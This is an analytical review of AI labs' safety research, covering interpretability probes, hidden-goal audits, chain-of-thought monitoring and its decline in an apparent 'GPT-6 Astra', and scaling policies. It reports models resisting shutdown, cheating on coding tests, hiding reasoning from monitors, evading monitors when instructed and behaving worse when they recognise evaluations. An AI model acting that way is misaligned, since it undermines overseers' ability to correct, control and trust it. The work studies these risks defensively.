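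The explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind couldn't investigate those models because it had no access to their internals. Its researchers speculated that models specialized for coding may treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the team had also developed AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how its behavior has changed. Other safety researchers at the company already use them to check the effects of their training methods.

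#### Probes in Gemini

Linear probes became the most practical result of the comparison because they can monitor conversations with almost no extra compute. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar size could double the compute required.

However, the near-perfect score of March 2025 did not carry over easily to a real product. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Nanda warned that people would probably be too impressed by the score. Users had not yet had much opportunity to attack probes, so nobody knew how well probes would withstand attacks.

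In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

One reason is that a basic probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 20 harmful tokens that score 3 each and 20 harmless ones that score −1 each. The average is 1, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. If the same 20 harmful tokens appear among 1,980 harmless ones, the average falls to −0.96 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so that harmless text doesn't dilute the signal.

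They also combined probes with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model, which in one setup checked only 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Google has deployed such probes in Gemini for its users, and Shah and Farquhar describe this as a complex change that affected many parts of the company's systems. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. The probes are a useful filter that takes little compute, but they are much less reliable than one would expect from a score of 0.999, especially against these attackers, who are the most important to stop.

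### Anthropic's auditing work and the 2027 goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the more ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The previous month, Marks and his colleagues had published an experiment that came close to directly testing Anthropic's 2023 hope. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams of researchers to find it. Some teams could use a sparse autoencoder. Most teams succeeded, and a team with the autoencoder finished first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team's one member in New York found the answer before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

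This is good evidence that features can help people discover something they did not know about a model, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a model whose flaws nobody had planted. The teams knew they were looking for something, and they had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Marks later acknowledged that an ordinary search of the data by meaning was also a good way to find the goal.

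Anthropic also used a model's activations to fix one of its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When a team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time.

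The best method, a steering vector that the team calculated from the difference between just two prompts, did at least as well as autoencoder features. Google DeepMind's researchers said that in 2024 they would have predicted a clear advantage for autoencoders on this kind of task. They also noted that such a vector could contain some misaligned tendencies, in which case subtracting it would cause bad behavior that the model would not otherwise show, but they doubted that this had happened here.

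In a progress update on 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired one of its alignment goals and wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments. It added that evidence from interpretability appeared in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. This shows that interpretability is now a routine part of Anthropic's safety work, which it was not in 2023. But a method could contribute useful evidence to every system card and still fail to detect most problems, including the most dangerous one.

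Amodei's goal has a date, unlike most of the 2023 bets, but it is hard to score because nobody knows how many problems a model has. The best substitute for that count would be to plant many different flaws in models and report how often interpretability and other methods find them. Anthropic says it has used deliberately flawed models to challenge its safety arguments, though less extensively than it had planned. With little time left, the published evidence supports the claim that interpretability sometimes detects important problems, but not yet that it does so reliably or detects most of them.

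Nanda thinks interpretability will never guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once seen a low chance of interpretability being an enormous success and now saw "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's statement appeared, an OpenAI interpretability researcher defended the older goal of full understanding in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher compared simple methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages, which give one clue at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. Full understanding matters most for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where two very different explanations can predict the same behavior.

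The post also argues that AGI may be very different from today's models, and that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Google DeepMind's approach depends more on the first dangerous systems resembling current ones, which its researchers consider likely if AGI arrives soon.

OpenAI's team reported some progress in explaining model behavior with fewer components. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. With 64 channels per head, the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. The OpenAI team trained models with few internal connections and explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these were new models built to be easy to understand. The researcher guessed that the technique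 could extend to existing models but had not shown this.

A commenter objected that large models contain too much detail for any person to understand, and that ruling out hidden structure would require checking all of it. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, so it is hard to tell what the component did. The commenter added that if the aim is only to find better partial explanations, it is unclear how this differs from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter answered that optimizing against a simple warning signal may teach a model to avoid the signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

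In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford researcher argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. Nanda also compares interpretability to biology but draws a more modest lesson, that biologists have done a great deal of good without ever fully understanding an organism.

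Autoencoders could still be useful under either approach. In a 2025 statement, Google DeepMind's researchers called them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and credited them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The researchers also acknowledged a study in which autoencoders detected personal information better than other methods, though not in English-only data. They advised using autoencoders for exploration and building a dataset once there is something specific to study.

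### Why the team published its failure

Kantamneni and colleagues remarked in their paper that there were surprisingly few negative results on autoencoders. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how this can happen. The team repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders, then tried hard to find a stronger competing method, and the advantage disappeared. They had wanted autoencoders to win, and a less persistent team could have published the early results as a success.

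Google DeepMind's team already published progress updates, modeled on Anthropic's monthly ones, for work that was too small or unfinished for a paper, including negative results. This made the findings easy to publish. The team also had a good reason to warn others, because it had put a lot of resources into the method and had encouraged outside researchers to use its autoencoders.

The admission did Google little harm, because it did not reveal that any product was unsafe and the company went on to use the winning method in Gemini. The team says it changed direction because it thought this was the best way to make AGI safe, and denies that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google. That may well be true, but its honesty here is not strong evidence of what it would publish about a failure in a deployed safeguard.

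Readers also rewarded the post. A curator at LessWrong promoted it for reporting negative results and a change of strategy without exaggerating either.

### Did it change the field?

Shah and Farquhar believe that the team's changes of strategy "significantly influenced" outside interpretability research, and there is some support for this. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda and describes it in terms very close to Google DeepMind's, including proxy tasks. Marks wrote in 2025 that interpretability researchers were focusing more on practical applications partly because Nanda had argued for it. The post by agarriga credits Nanda's enthusiasm, and the many young researchers he mentored, with much of the original popularity of autoencoders, which would have put him in a good position to reduce it.

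Other researchers were already moving in the same direction. In its December statement, Google DeepMind thanks Marks, Lindsey and at least seven others for making its main points earlier. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared a month before the March post. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had developed a similar approach, though the team prefers to explore freely and use objective tests at the end. Hadas Orgad and coauthors from 13 institutions, including Google DeepMind, have also taken up the complaint that interpretability research has little practical effect.

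Other researchers did not abandon autoencoders either. The ICML paper still described them in 2026 as a promising tool, while noting a growing number of negative results. A better way to test the claim would be to count the researchers working on autoencoders before and after March 2025 and ask those who switched why they did. Shah and Farquhar offer no such evidence. Their team probably sped up a change that was already under way, and "significantly" is plausible for the researchers closest to Nanda but unproven for the field as a whole.

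## Reading a model's chain of thought

Google DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown largely by reading its chain of thought. People can read this reasoning text without special tools, and a second AI model can check far more of it than people can. OpenAI is relying primarily on this kind of monitoring to check alignment.

### The case for leaving the text alone

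Developers train reasoning models largely on outcomes. A coding model, for example, gets a reward if its program passes the tests. Pachocki argues that if developers never supervise the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide misaligned ideas there.

Suppose a coding agent writes in its chain of thought that it will cheat on the tests, and then does so. If the developer penalizes that sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Without the penalty, the sentence remains useful as a warning.

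OpenAI designed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the text from pressure to supervise it. He adds in a footnote that hiding it also stopped competitors from training their own models on it. He says monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior) was always a bigger priority than this commercial benefit.

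In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. Reading the chain of thought could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. It was also a practical example of a weaker model supervising a stronger one, which the companies had been trying to achieve through scalable oversight.

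### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a separate argument for monitoring, based on how the models are built, in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and more than a dozen other organizations.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can return from the top to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps in a row, one per layer, if it writes nothing. If it writes 50 tokens of reasoning, it can do about 5,000, but that longer chain has to pass through the text.

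Models need to write out their reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learn ordinary language in pretraining and tend to keep using it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish needing to reason in writing from tending to do so even when it isn't necessary. That tendency can still expose misbehavior on easier tasks, but it is less dependable.

Even on a hard task, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the chain of thought. A model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. Korbak and colleagues also left open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning.

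They listed several ways in which developers could lose the ability to monitor models:

- Much more outcome-based training could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Developers could reward the text directly, for instance for being short or inoffensive.
- Training the final answers to look good could change the reasoning too, because the same network produces both.
- New architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything.

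Leaving a model's chain of thought unsupervised conflicts with Anthropic's earlier hopes for process-oriented learning and with Google DeepMind's 2023 plan to give feedback on a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought such supervision might still improve alignment substantially, so they warned against promising to preserve the chain of thought unconditionally. They took no position on showing it to users, who could report problems but whose access might also pressure a company to make the text look safe.

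Schulman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan, and Sutskever endorsed the paper after leaving OpenAI. It represents its authors' individual views, so the companies did not promise to follow its advice.

### What models leave out

Much of the doubt about chains of thought comes from tests with hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study measured how often models mention hints they used. Korbak and colleagues cite it among the evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

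*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025), by Chua and Evans, two researchers outside the three companies, reports a test of this kind. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The reasoning model did much better, but it still omitted the cue's influence in about two cases in five. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models makes the explanations less faithful, which supports the advice to keep such pressure off the chain of thought.

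The rates also depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also describes an earlier test on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The paper concludes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

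These results are compatible with the argument for monitoring, mainly because the tests are easy. A model can use a hint and answer B without mentioning the hint. Korbak and colleagues objected that such tests don't separate what a model needs to write from what it tends to write, and that most use simple questions. Sabotaging a large project unnoticed would probably take long planning, and a monitor would look for that planning.

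Faithfulness is also different from usefulness. A chain of thought can misdescribe how a model did its arithmetic and still reveal that the model plans to cheat. It can also seem honest but omit the one fact a monitor needs, a problem that *Lie to Me* notes in earlier research.

However, a model with access to important systems could do serious damage in a single easy step that needs no planning. As models improve, they can also do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so evidence that monitoring works on today's hard tasks may not apply to the next model.

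### Google DeepMind's claim of influence

Shah and Farquhar say that when their team started this work, they mostly heard that the chain of thought was unfaithful and therefore effectively useless. Their impression is that the team "meaningfully moved the field" toward treating it as a useful tool worth preserving, and that this led to a tentative industry consensus.

To support this view, the team tested the necessity argument in experiments and proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much a new architecture can compute without writing out the steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives an easy-to-run test in which an AI model rates legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both are only proxies for whether a monitor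 would catch misbehavior.

Google DeepMind shares the credit, though. OpenAI was already hiding its models' reasoning to protect it when o1-preview came out, and Baker and colleagues published their results four months before the position paper. The position paper's two lead authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The three senior authors were Shah, Baker of OpenAI and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic.

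The claim is most convincing for the necessity argument, which the position paper illustrates in its first figure. It is less convincing for the rule against supervising the chain of thought, which OpenAI reached separately. Shah and Farquhar call the claim an impression and offer no survey or count of researchers who changed their minds.

### OpenAI's measurements

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces them, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the details. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which steps it took, or whether it cheated in its code.

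The score combines two rates:

score = (share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of harmless cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

Guan and colleagues concluded that training at the scale used at the time was not materially reducing monitorability. But on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI later released test data and code for other developers and added results to the system cards of older models, including o3. Korbak and colleagues had recommended developing such tests and publishing the results.

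In March 2026 OpenAI was still optimistic, as the title of its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* shows. Models that can't shape their reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either, and this was reassuring for about six months.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none. In several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

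It persisted in two tests. In one, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint studies had found the same omission in older models. Oddly, Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better than before.

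OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is controlling the form of the reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase when asked. The other is solving competition math problems without written reasoning, measured by how long humans take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
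|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem solved without written reasoning (UK institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The institute warned that the math result might be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes got past the company's monitors, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a task.

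OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control. It is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture don't explain the increase. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a forum post, suggests that the loss of monitorability is related to a new technique called recurrent depth. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the model and its training.

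#### Three reasons for relying on it less

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so they can no longer keep supervision entirely away from the reasoning.
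- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Astra's greater control over its text is an example.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. This reduces the number of tasks to which the necessity argument applies.

Pachocki, who also co-wrote the position paper, hopes that OpenAI can recover some of what it has lost. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another forum post, calls it alarming that OpenAI's main bet is weakening by the company's own account.

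The loss of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, also affects how much to trust the overview's claim that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an AI monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehavior. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

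OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its better alignment results. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that developers might accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, or return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI called Astra's loss of monitorability "substantial", which makes the release harder to defend on those terms. The company did extend monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools, and this monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning.

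### Scoring the bet

Pachocki's essay gives the bet no deadline or test of success, so it has to be scored in parts, as of late 2026.

The claim that reading a model's reasoning helps catch misbehavior has held up. In OpenAI's September tests, monitors that could see the reasoning still did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions.

The argument that a model's reasoning stays monitorable if the model has no incentive to hide it has held up less well. OpenAI says it tried to avoid supervising the reasoning, but monitorability still fell. Indirect pressure may have mattered more than the company expected. Avoiding supervision may also not have been enough, because a model with no incentive to hide its reasoning may still need to write down less and less of it.

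The necessity argument has held up in the published tests so far, but it applies to fewer tasks with each more capable model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that this matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because developers would have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. If the UK institute's math estimate is right, the length of problem a model can solve without written reasoning grew more than eightfold between Sol and Astra, and the same may be happening with abilities that matter more for safety.

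The companies are already preparing for chain-of-thought monitoring to stop working. Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. They also want interpretability to be ready for models without readable reasoning. OpenAI is working on monitors that can read a model's internal activity. It has also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't define this limit, so outsiders could not tell if a later model crossed it.

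## Google DeepMind's summaries of 2024 and 2026

Monitoring was a small part of Google DeepMind's plans in August 2024, when Shah and colleagues mentioned it near the end of their summary, in a list of areas that needed more investment. In July 2026 it was the first area that Shah and Farquhar covered in detail. By then the team had helped build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally. Shah and Farquhar didn't review the 2024 plans one by one.

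### The 2024 plans, two years on

The table covers the plans in the last section of the 2024 summary and a few that appear earlier in it.

| Plan in August 2024 | Mark | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the team's overall approach to AGI safety | Done | The team published it in April 2025 and uses it to organize its work |
| Invest in monitoring | Done | Monitoring is one of the team's main areas |
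| Invest in adversarial training and uncertainty estimation | Not mentioned | Both appear in the April 2025 paper |
| Test such safeguards partly with methods from AI control | Changed | Control is now a line of defense with its own roadmap |
| Decide which safeguards each dangerous level of capability calls for | Done | Version 2 of the Frontier Safety Framework gives much more detail |
| Find a debate protocol that asks less of an honest AI | Partly done | The team published prover-estimator debate |
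| Train AI judges, then debaters, and check whether debate works better | Not mentioned | The team has not published its recent debate experiments |

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, and uncertainty estimation means getting a model to recognize when it is unsure. Shah and Farquhar don't say whether the team gave these up or left them to others at Google.

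The team didn't openly drop any of the plans on its list. Its biggest reversal was dropping its work on sparse autoencoders, which wasn't on the list because it was already the interpretability researchers' main focus in August 2024.

Replies to comments on the 2024 post added some details. One reader asked how the team could train AI judges to imitate people once the debates became too hard for people to judge. A team member answered that AI judges mainly served to speed up experiments, and that the team imagined using human judges to align a real model. Another reader asked whether the test questions might have been in the models' training data. The reply was that the team probably hadn't checked this in any depth, but it couldn't be the main reason debate showed no advantage, because the judges' accuracy was well short of 100%.

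In a February 2025 recruitment post, Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah made a forecast that is easier to check. He listed six things he hoped the team would accomplish by the end of the year and guessed that it would manage four or five "in spirit".

Three of the goals look done. The team published its roadmap, studied in depth how written reasoning helps with monitoring and how that might break, and developed safeguards based on model internals that beat the alternatives at least on cost. Another goal had two parts, and the team completed the first by building new tests of whether models can act stealthily. The second part was a sketch of a safety case based on monitoring, and a separate goal was a similar sketch for misuse. The April 2025 paper briefly outlines both kinds of argument, but whether these outlines count is debatable. The last goal, to show debate beating strong alternatives on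 a realistic task, can't be scored because the experiments are unpublished.

Shah's forecast was therefore plausible, but outsiders can confirm only about three successes. Shah and Farquhar didn't return to it in July 2026.

### The April 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the ways AI could seriously harm humanity into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Misalignment is harm that the AI knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms the AI doesn't foresee, and structural risks come from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), on the company's website, gave a small example of misalignment in which an AI hacks a cinema's ticketing system to get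 its user seats that are already taken.

The team proposed two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers would first try to train an aligned model, using better supervision and a wider range of training situations. In case that fails, they would also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they didn't trust.

The approach depends on five assumptions:

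- Developers will keep building AI much as they do now, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
- AI abilities won't stop at the human level, so people will need AI help to supervise it.
- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though the timing is very uncertain.
- AI systems that automate research could speed up progress and leave little time to react.
- Abilities won't jump suddenly if the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually.

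The last assumption allows for very fast progress. If AI systems made research effort double every month instead of every year, abilities would improve much faster, but still in modest steps. Developers could therefore test their methods on each new model before building the next, if testing sped up too.

Because powerful AI might arrive soon, the team wanted an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing ways of building AI. The team focused on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It left superintelligence for later, hoping that each aligned generation of AI would help align the next. Under the 2024 post, in an argument about debates the judge can't follow, a team member had similarly suggested moving up in stages to keep the gap between judge and debaters fairly small.

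According to the paper, only the first line of defense makes this possible. An aligned model will try its best to align its successor, while a misaligned model that developers have merely contained might do poor work or sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect.

The team was unusually clear about what would undermine its plans. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of its research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a different paradigm took over, many of its plans would no longer be appropriate, and it would have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

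The paper deferred one risk that already deserves another look, "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it learns during use. One reason was that AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot. As one sign of this, Shah and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading models have since largely mastered the original puzzles. That doesn't show that goals will drift, but the team had recommended watching this ability, and Shah and Farquhar don't mention the subject in 2026.

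Jack Clark of Anthropic, writing in Import AI (2025), praised Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment and was puzzled that such warnings didn't draw more attention. Shah wrote in a forum comment that he almost never calls the paper a "plan", because AI safety researchers now expect a plan to include elements such as an estimate of how likely it is to fail. He thought that saying Google DeepMind has no plan would be misleading, but not wrong. He objected to the claim that Google DeepMind's plan is to have AI do the alignment research. The paper treats automation as a way to speed up that research, whereas OpenAI made it the main aim.

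### Why the team moved to current models

The team used to prefer conceptual methods that might scale to superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. A commenter on the 2024 post thought the team should do much more practical work, such as defending current models against attacks. A team member disagreed, but only for the period "while models are still not that capable", guessing that doing only such work would slow the team's research about tenfold.

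By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar thought this period was over. Their new Deep Alignment group looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with Gemini teams to put them into production. They give three reasons:

- Current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so alignment methods have a good chance of carrying over.
- Early choices may have lasting effects, as they might on whether future models reason in readable text.
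- Timelines may be short. If near-future Gemini models do AI research themselves, those are the models that need to be aligned.

The April 2025 paper had already made much of this argument, since a team that expects each generation of models to help align the next has to start with one of them. Shah had also written in the February 2025 post that he once wanted the team to work on whatever seemed most important, but had come to prefer work that Google would eventually use or that only a leading AI company could do well. Google DeepMind had also formed an Applied Interpretability group to make models safer in production.

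The evidence for the three reasons is uneven. Shah and Farquhar link to studies of Gemini's training that give the second reason some support, because they found that odd habits can pass from one Gemini model to another. But none of these studies tests whether a method that aligns today's model also works on its successors. Anthropic's August 2026 study found that gains in alignment could carry over to somewhat larger models, but those models were still small.

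A fair test of the first reason would be to apply a method that made one version of Gemini safer, unchanged, to the next two versions. If the benefit kept disappearing, that reason would look wrong. The move could also be a mistake if the systems that speed up AI research work very differently from today's, or if Google's other safety teams would have made the same improvements anyway. Long timelines would weaken the third reason and make the time taken from research on stronger systems a greater loss.

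In the team's companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they expect much of the work on current AI systems not to generalize to the systems that pose significant risks. This seems to contradict the summary. Both can be true if most work on current models doesn't carry over and Deep Alignment can pick out the part that does, but then the whole case depends on the team's ability to choose that work.

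They also admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to some valuable work on present ones. Their example was research inspired by the "persona selection model", the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. This is the best evidence that the old policy had a drawback, but it appears in the job advertisement, not the summary.

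### The Frontier Safety Framework

In 2024 Shah and colleagues accepted the criticism that the first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments. They replied that the science was young and that what mattered was whether the work got done. As evidence they cited their tests of Gemini 1.5, which they thought were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. One commenter found this alarming. The Framework said that Google would "formulate a response plan" when a model reached a warning threshold. The commenter argued that promising unspecified action was hardly a safety strategy, and wanted companies to say exactly what would make them stop.

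Shah and colleagues had also written that they had shown this kind of policy can work at a large technology company. That claim was premature, since the team had only just published the first version of its policy.

Shah and Farquhar describe three main updates. Version 2 clarified which security and deployment safeguards Google would expect at each level of dangerous capability, and added a section on misalignment. Version 3 added harmful manipulation as a risk. Version 3.1 created a category for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

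Shah and Farquhar say that version 2 made Google the first company with a section on misalignment in such a framework. They distinguish misalignment from AI systems acting autonomously or automating AI research, though they concede that these overlap. A reader who counts those risks as misalignment might credit an earlier framework. In February 2025 Shah had made a narrower claim, that Google's was the first policy to address deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its goals differ from its developers'. Shah and Farquhar don't mention that two nonprofits, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised on the section, as Dragan and colleagues reported.

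Google DeepMind's more important claim is that the Framework played a key role in keeping Google aware of severe risks and in getting it to develop safeguards well before it needed them. Its example, the misuse probes in Gemini, is a good one, but outsiders would need to know when and why Google started work on them to judge how much the Framework mattered.

### Important or tractable

Shah and Farquhar are most candid about alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has bad intentions. They write that a project in this area is usually either important or tractable, "but not both". Automated auditing, in which an AI system probes a model for bad behavior, is tractable, but they aren't sure that it matters for existential safety. A test that could catch a model deliberately hiding its aims would matter a great deal, but building one seems nearly impossible.

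The team has built some tests anyway. Its honeypots give a model a chance to sabotage something in situations taken from real use, so that the model is less likely to realize it is being tested. Farquhar and Shah don't expect honeypots to matter much for current systems or for superintelligence, but think they may for systems in between. A very competent schemer would probably avoid them.

Evaluations can give misleading results. Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they recognized an evaluation, because they treated it as a test of strategic skill.

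This judgment also makes the move to current models harder to assess, because Deep Alignment needs some way to tell whether its changes have made Gemini more aligned, and the team doubts the importance of the tests it can easily run. Better scores would be encouraging, but the tests could miss the most dangerous failures.

### What the summaries leave out

The summaries explain well why the team did each piece of work, and they link to most of the published research, so readers can check the details. In the 2024 summary, the team also admits several shortcomings. Tracr, a tool for building models whose workings researchers already know, got less use than the team had hoped because those models were too unlike ordinary ones, a risk the team had known about from the start. A project on how models store facts fell short of its main goal, though it ruled out some simple explanations. Another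 project tried to refute the hope that researchers could find a model's beliefs by looking for a few "truth-like" features, but it didn't quite succeed.

Shah and Farquhar report only one comparable failure, sparse autoencoders, over a slightly longer period. The team may have had fewer failures. Shah wrote in 2025 that he preferred "roofshots", fairly obvious projects that mainly need good execution, to ambitious attempts at a breakthrough, and a team that works this way should fail less often. Or Shah and Farquhar may have left some failures out. Neither summary grades the work against earlier goals, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

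The 2026 summary also has no section on future plans. The plans are in the hiring post, where Farquhar and Shah write that they have done much of the easy work on monitoring written reasoning and will work more on models whose reasoning people can't read. They expect safety to depend on control measures in the near future, although according to the argument in their 2025 paper, control can't get one generation of AI to align the next. They acknowledge this limit, calling alignment "the only potentially scalable approach that we know of".

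## Anthropic's grading of its scaling policy and safety goals

Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic publicly grades its earlier goals, first for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and then for the dated safety goals that partly replaced it. Anthropic wrote the RSP to decide when its safety work was good enough for a more capable model, though the policy isn't a research program.

### What the policy was supposed to do

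When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of the policy on 24 February, it also explained what it had hoped for when it wrote the first version in September 2023. The first version consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The company sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models needing them were still several generations away.

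Anthropic's theory of change had four parts:

- Internal forcing function: employees would treat the safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so would work on them faster.
- Race to the top: other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws.
- Consensus about risk: when a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.
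- Coordination with governments: some later safeguards would be too hard for one company, but by then governments would see the danger and help.

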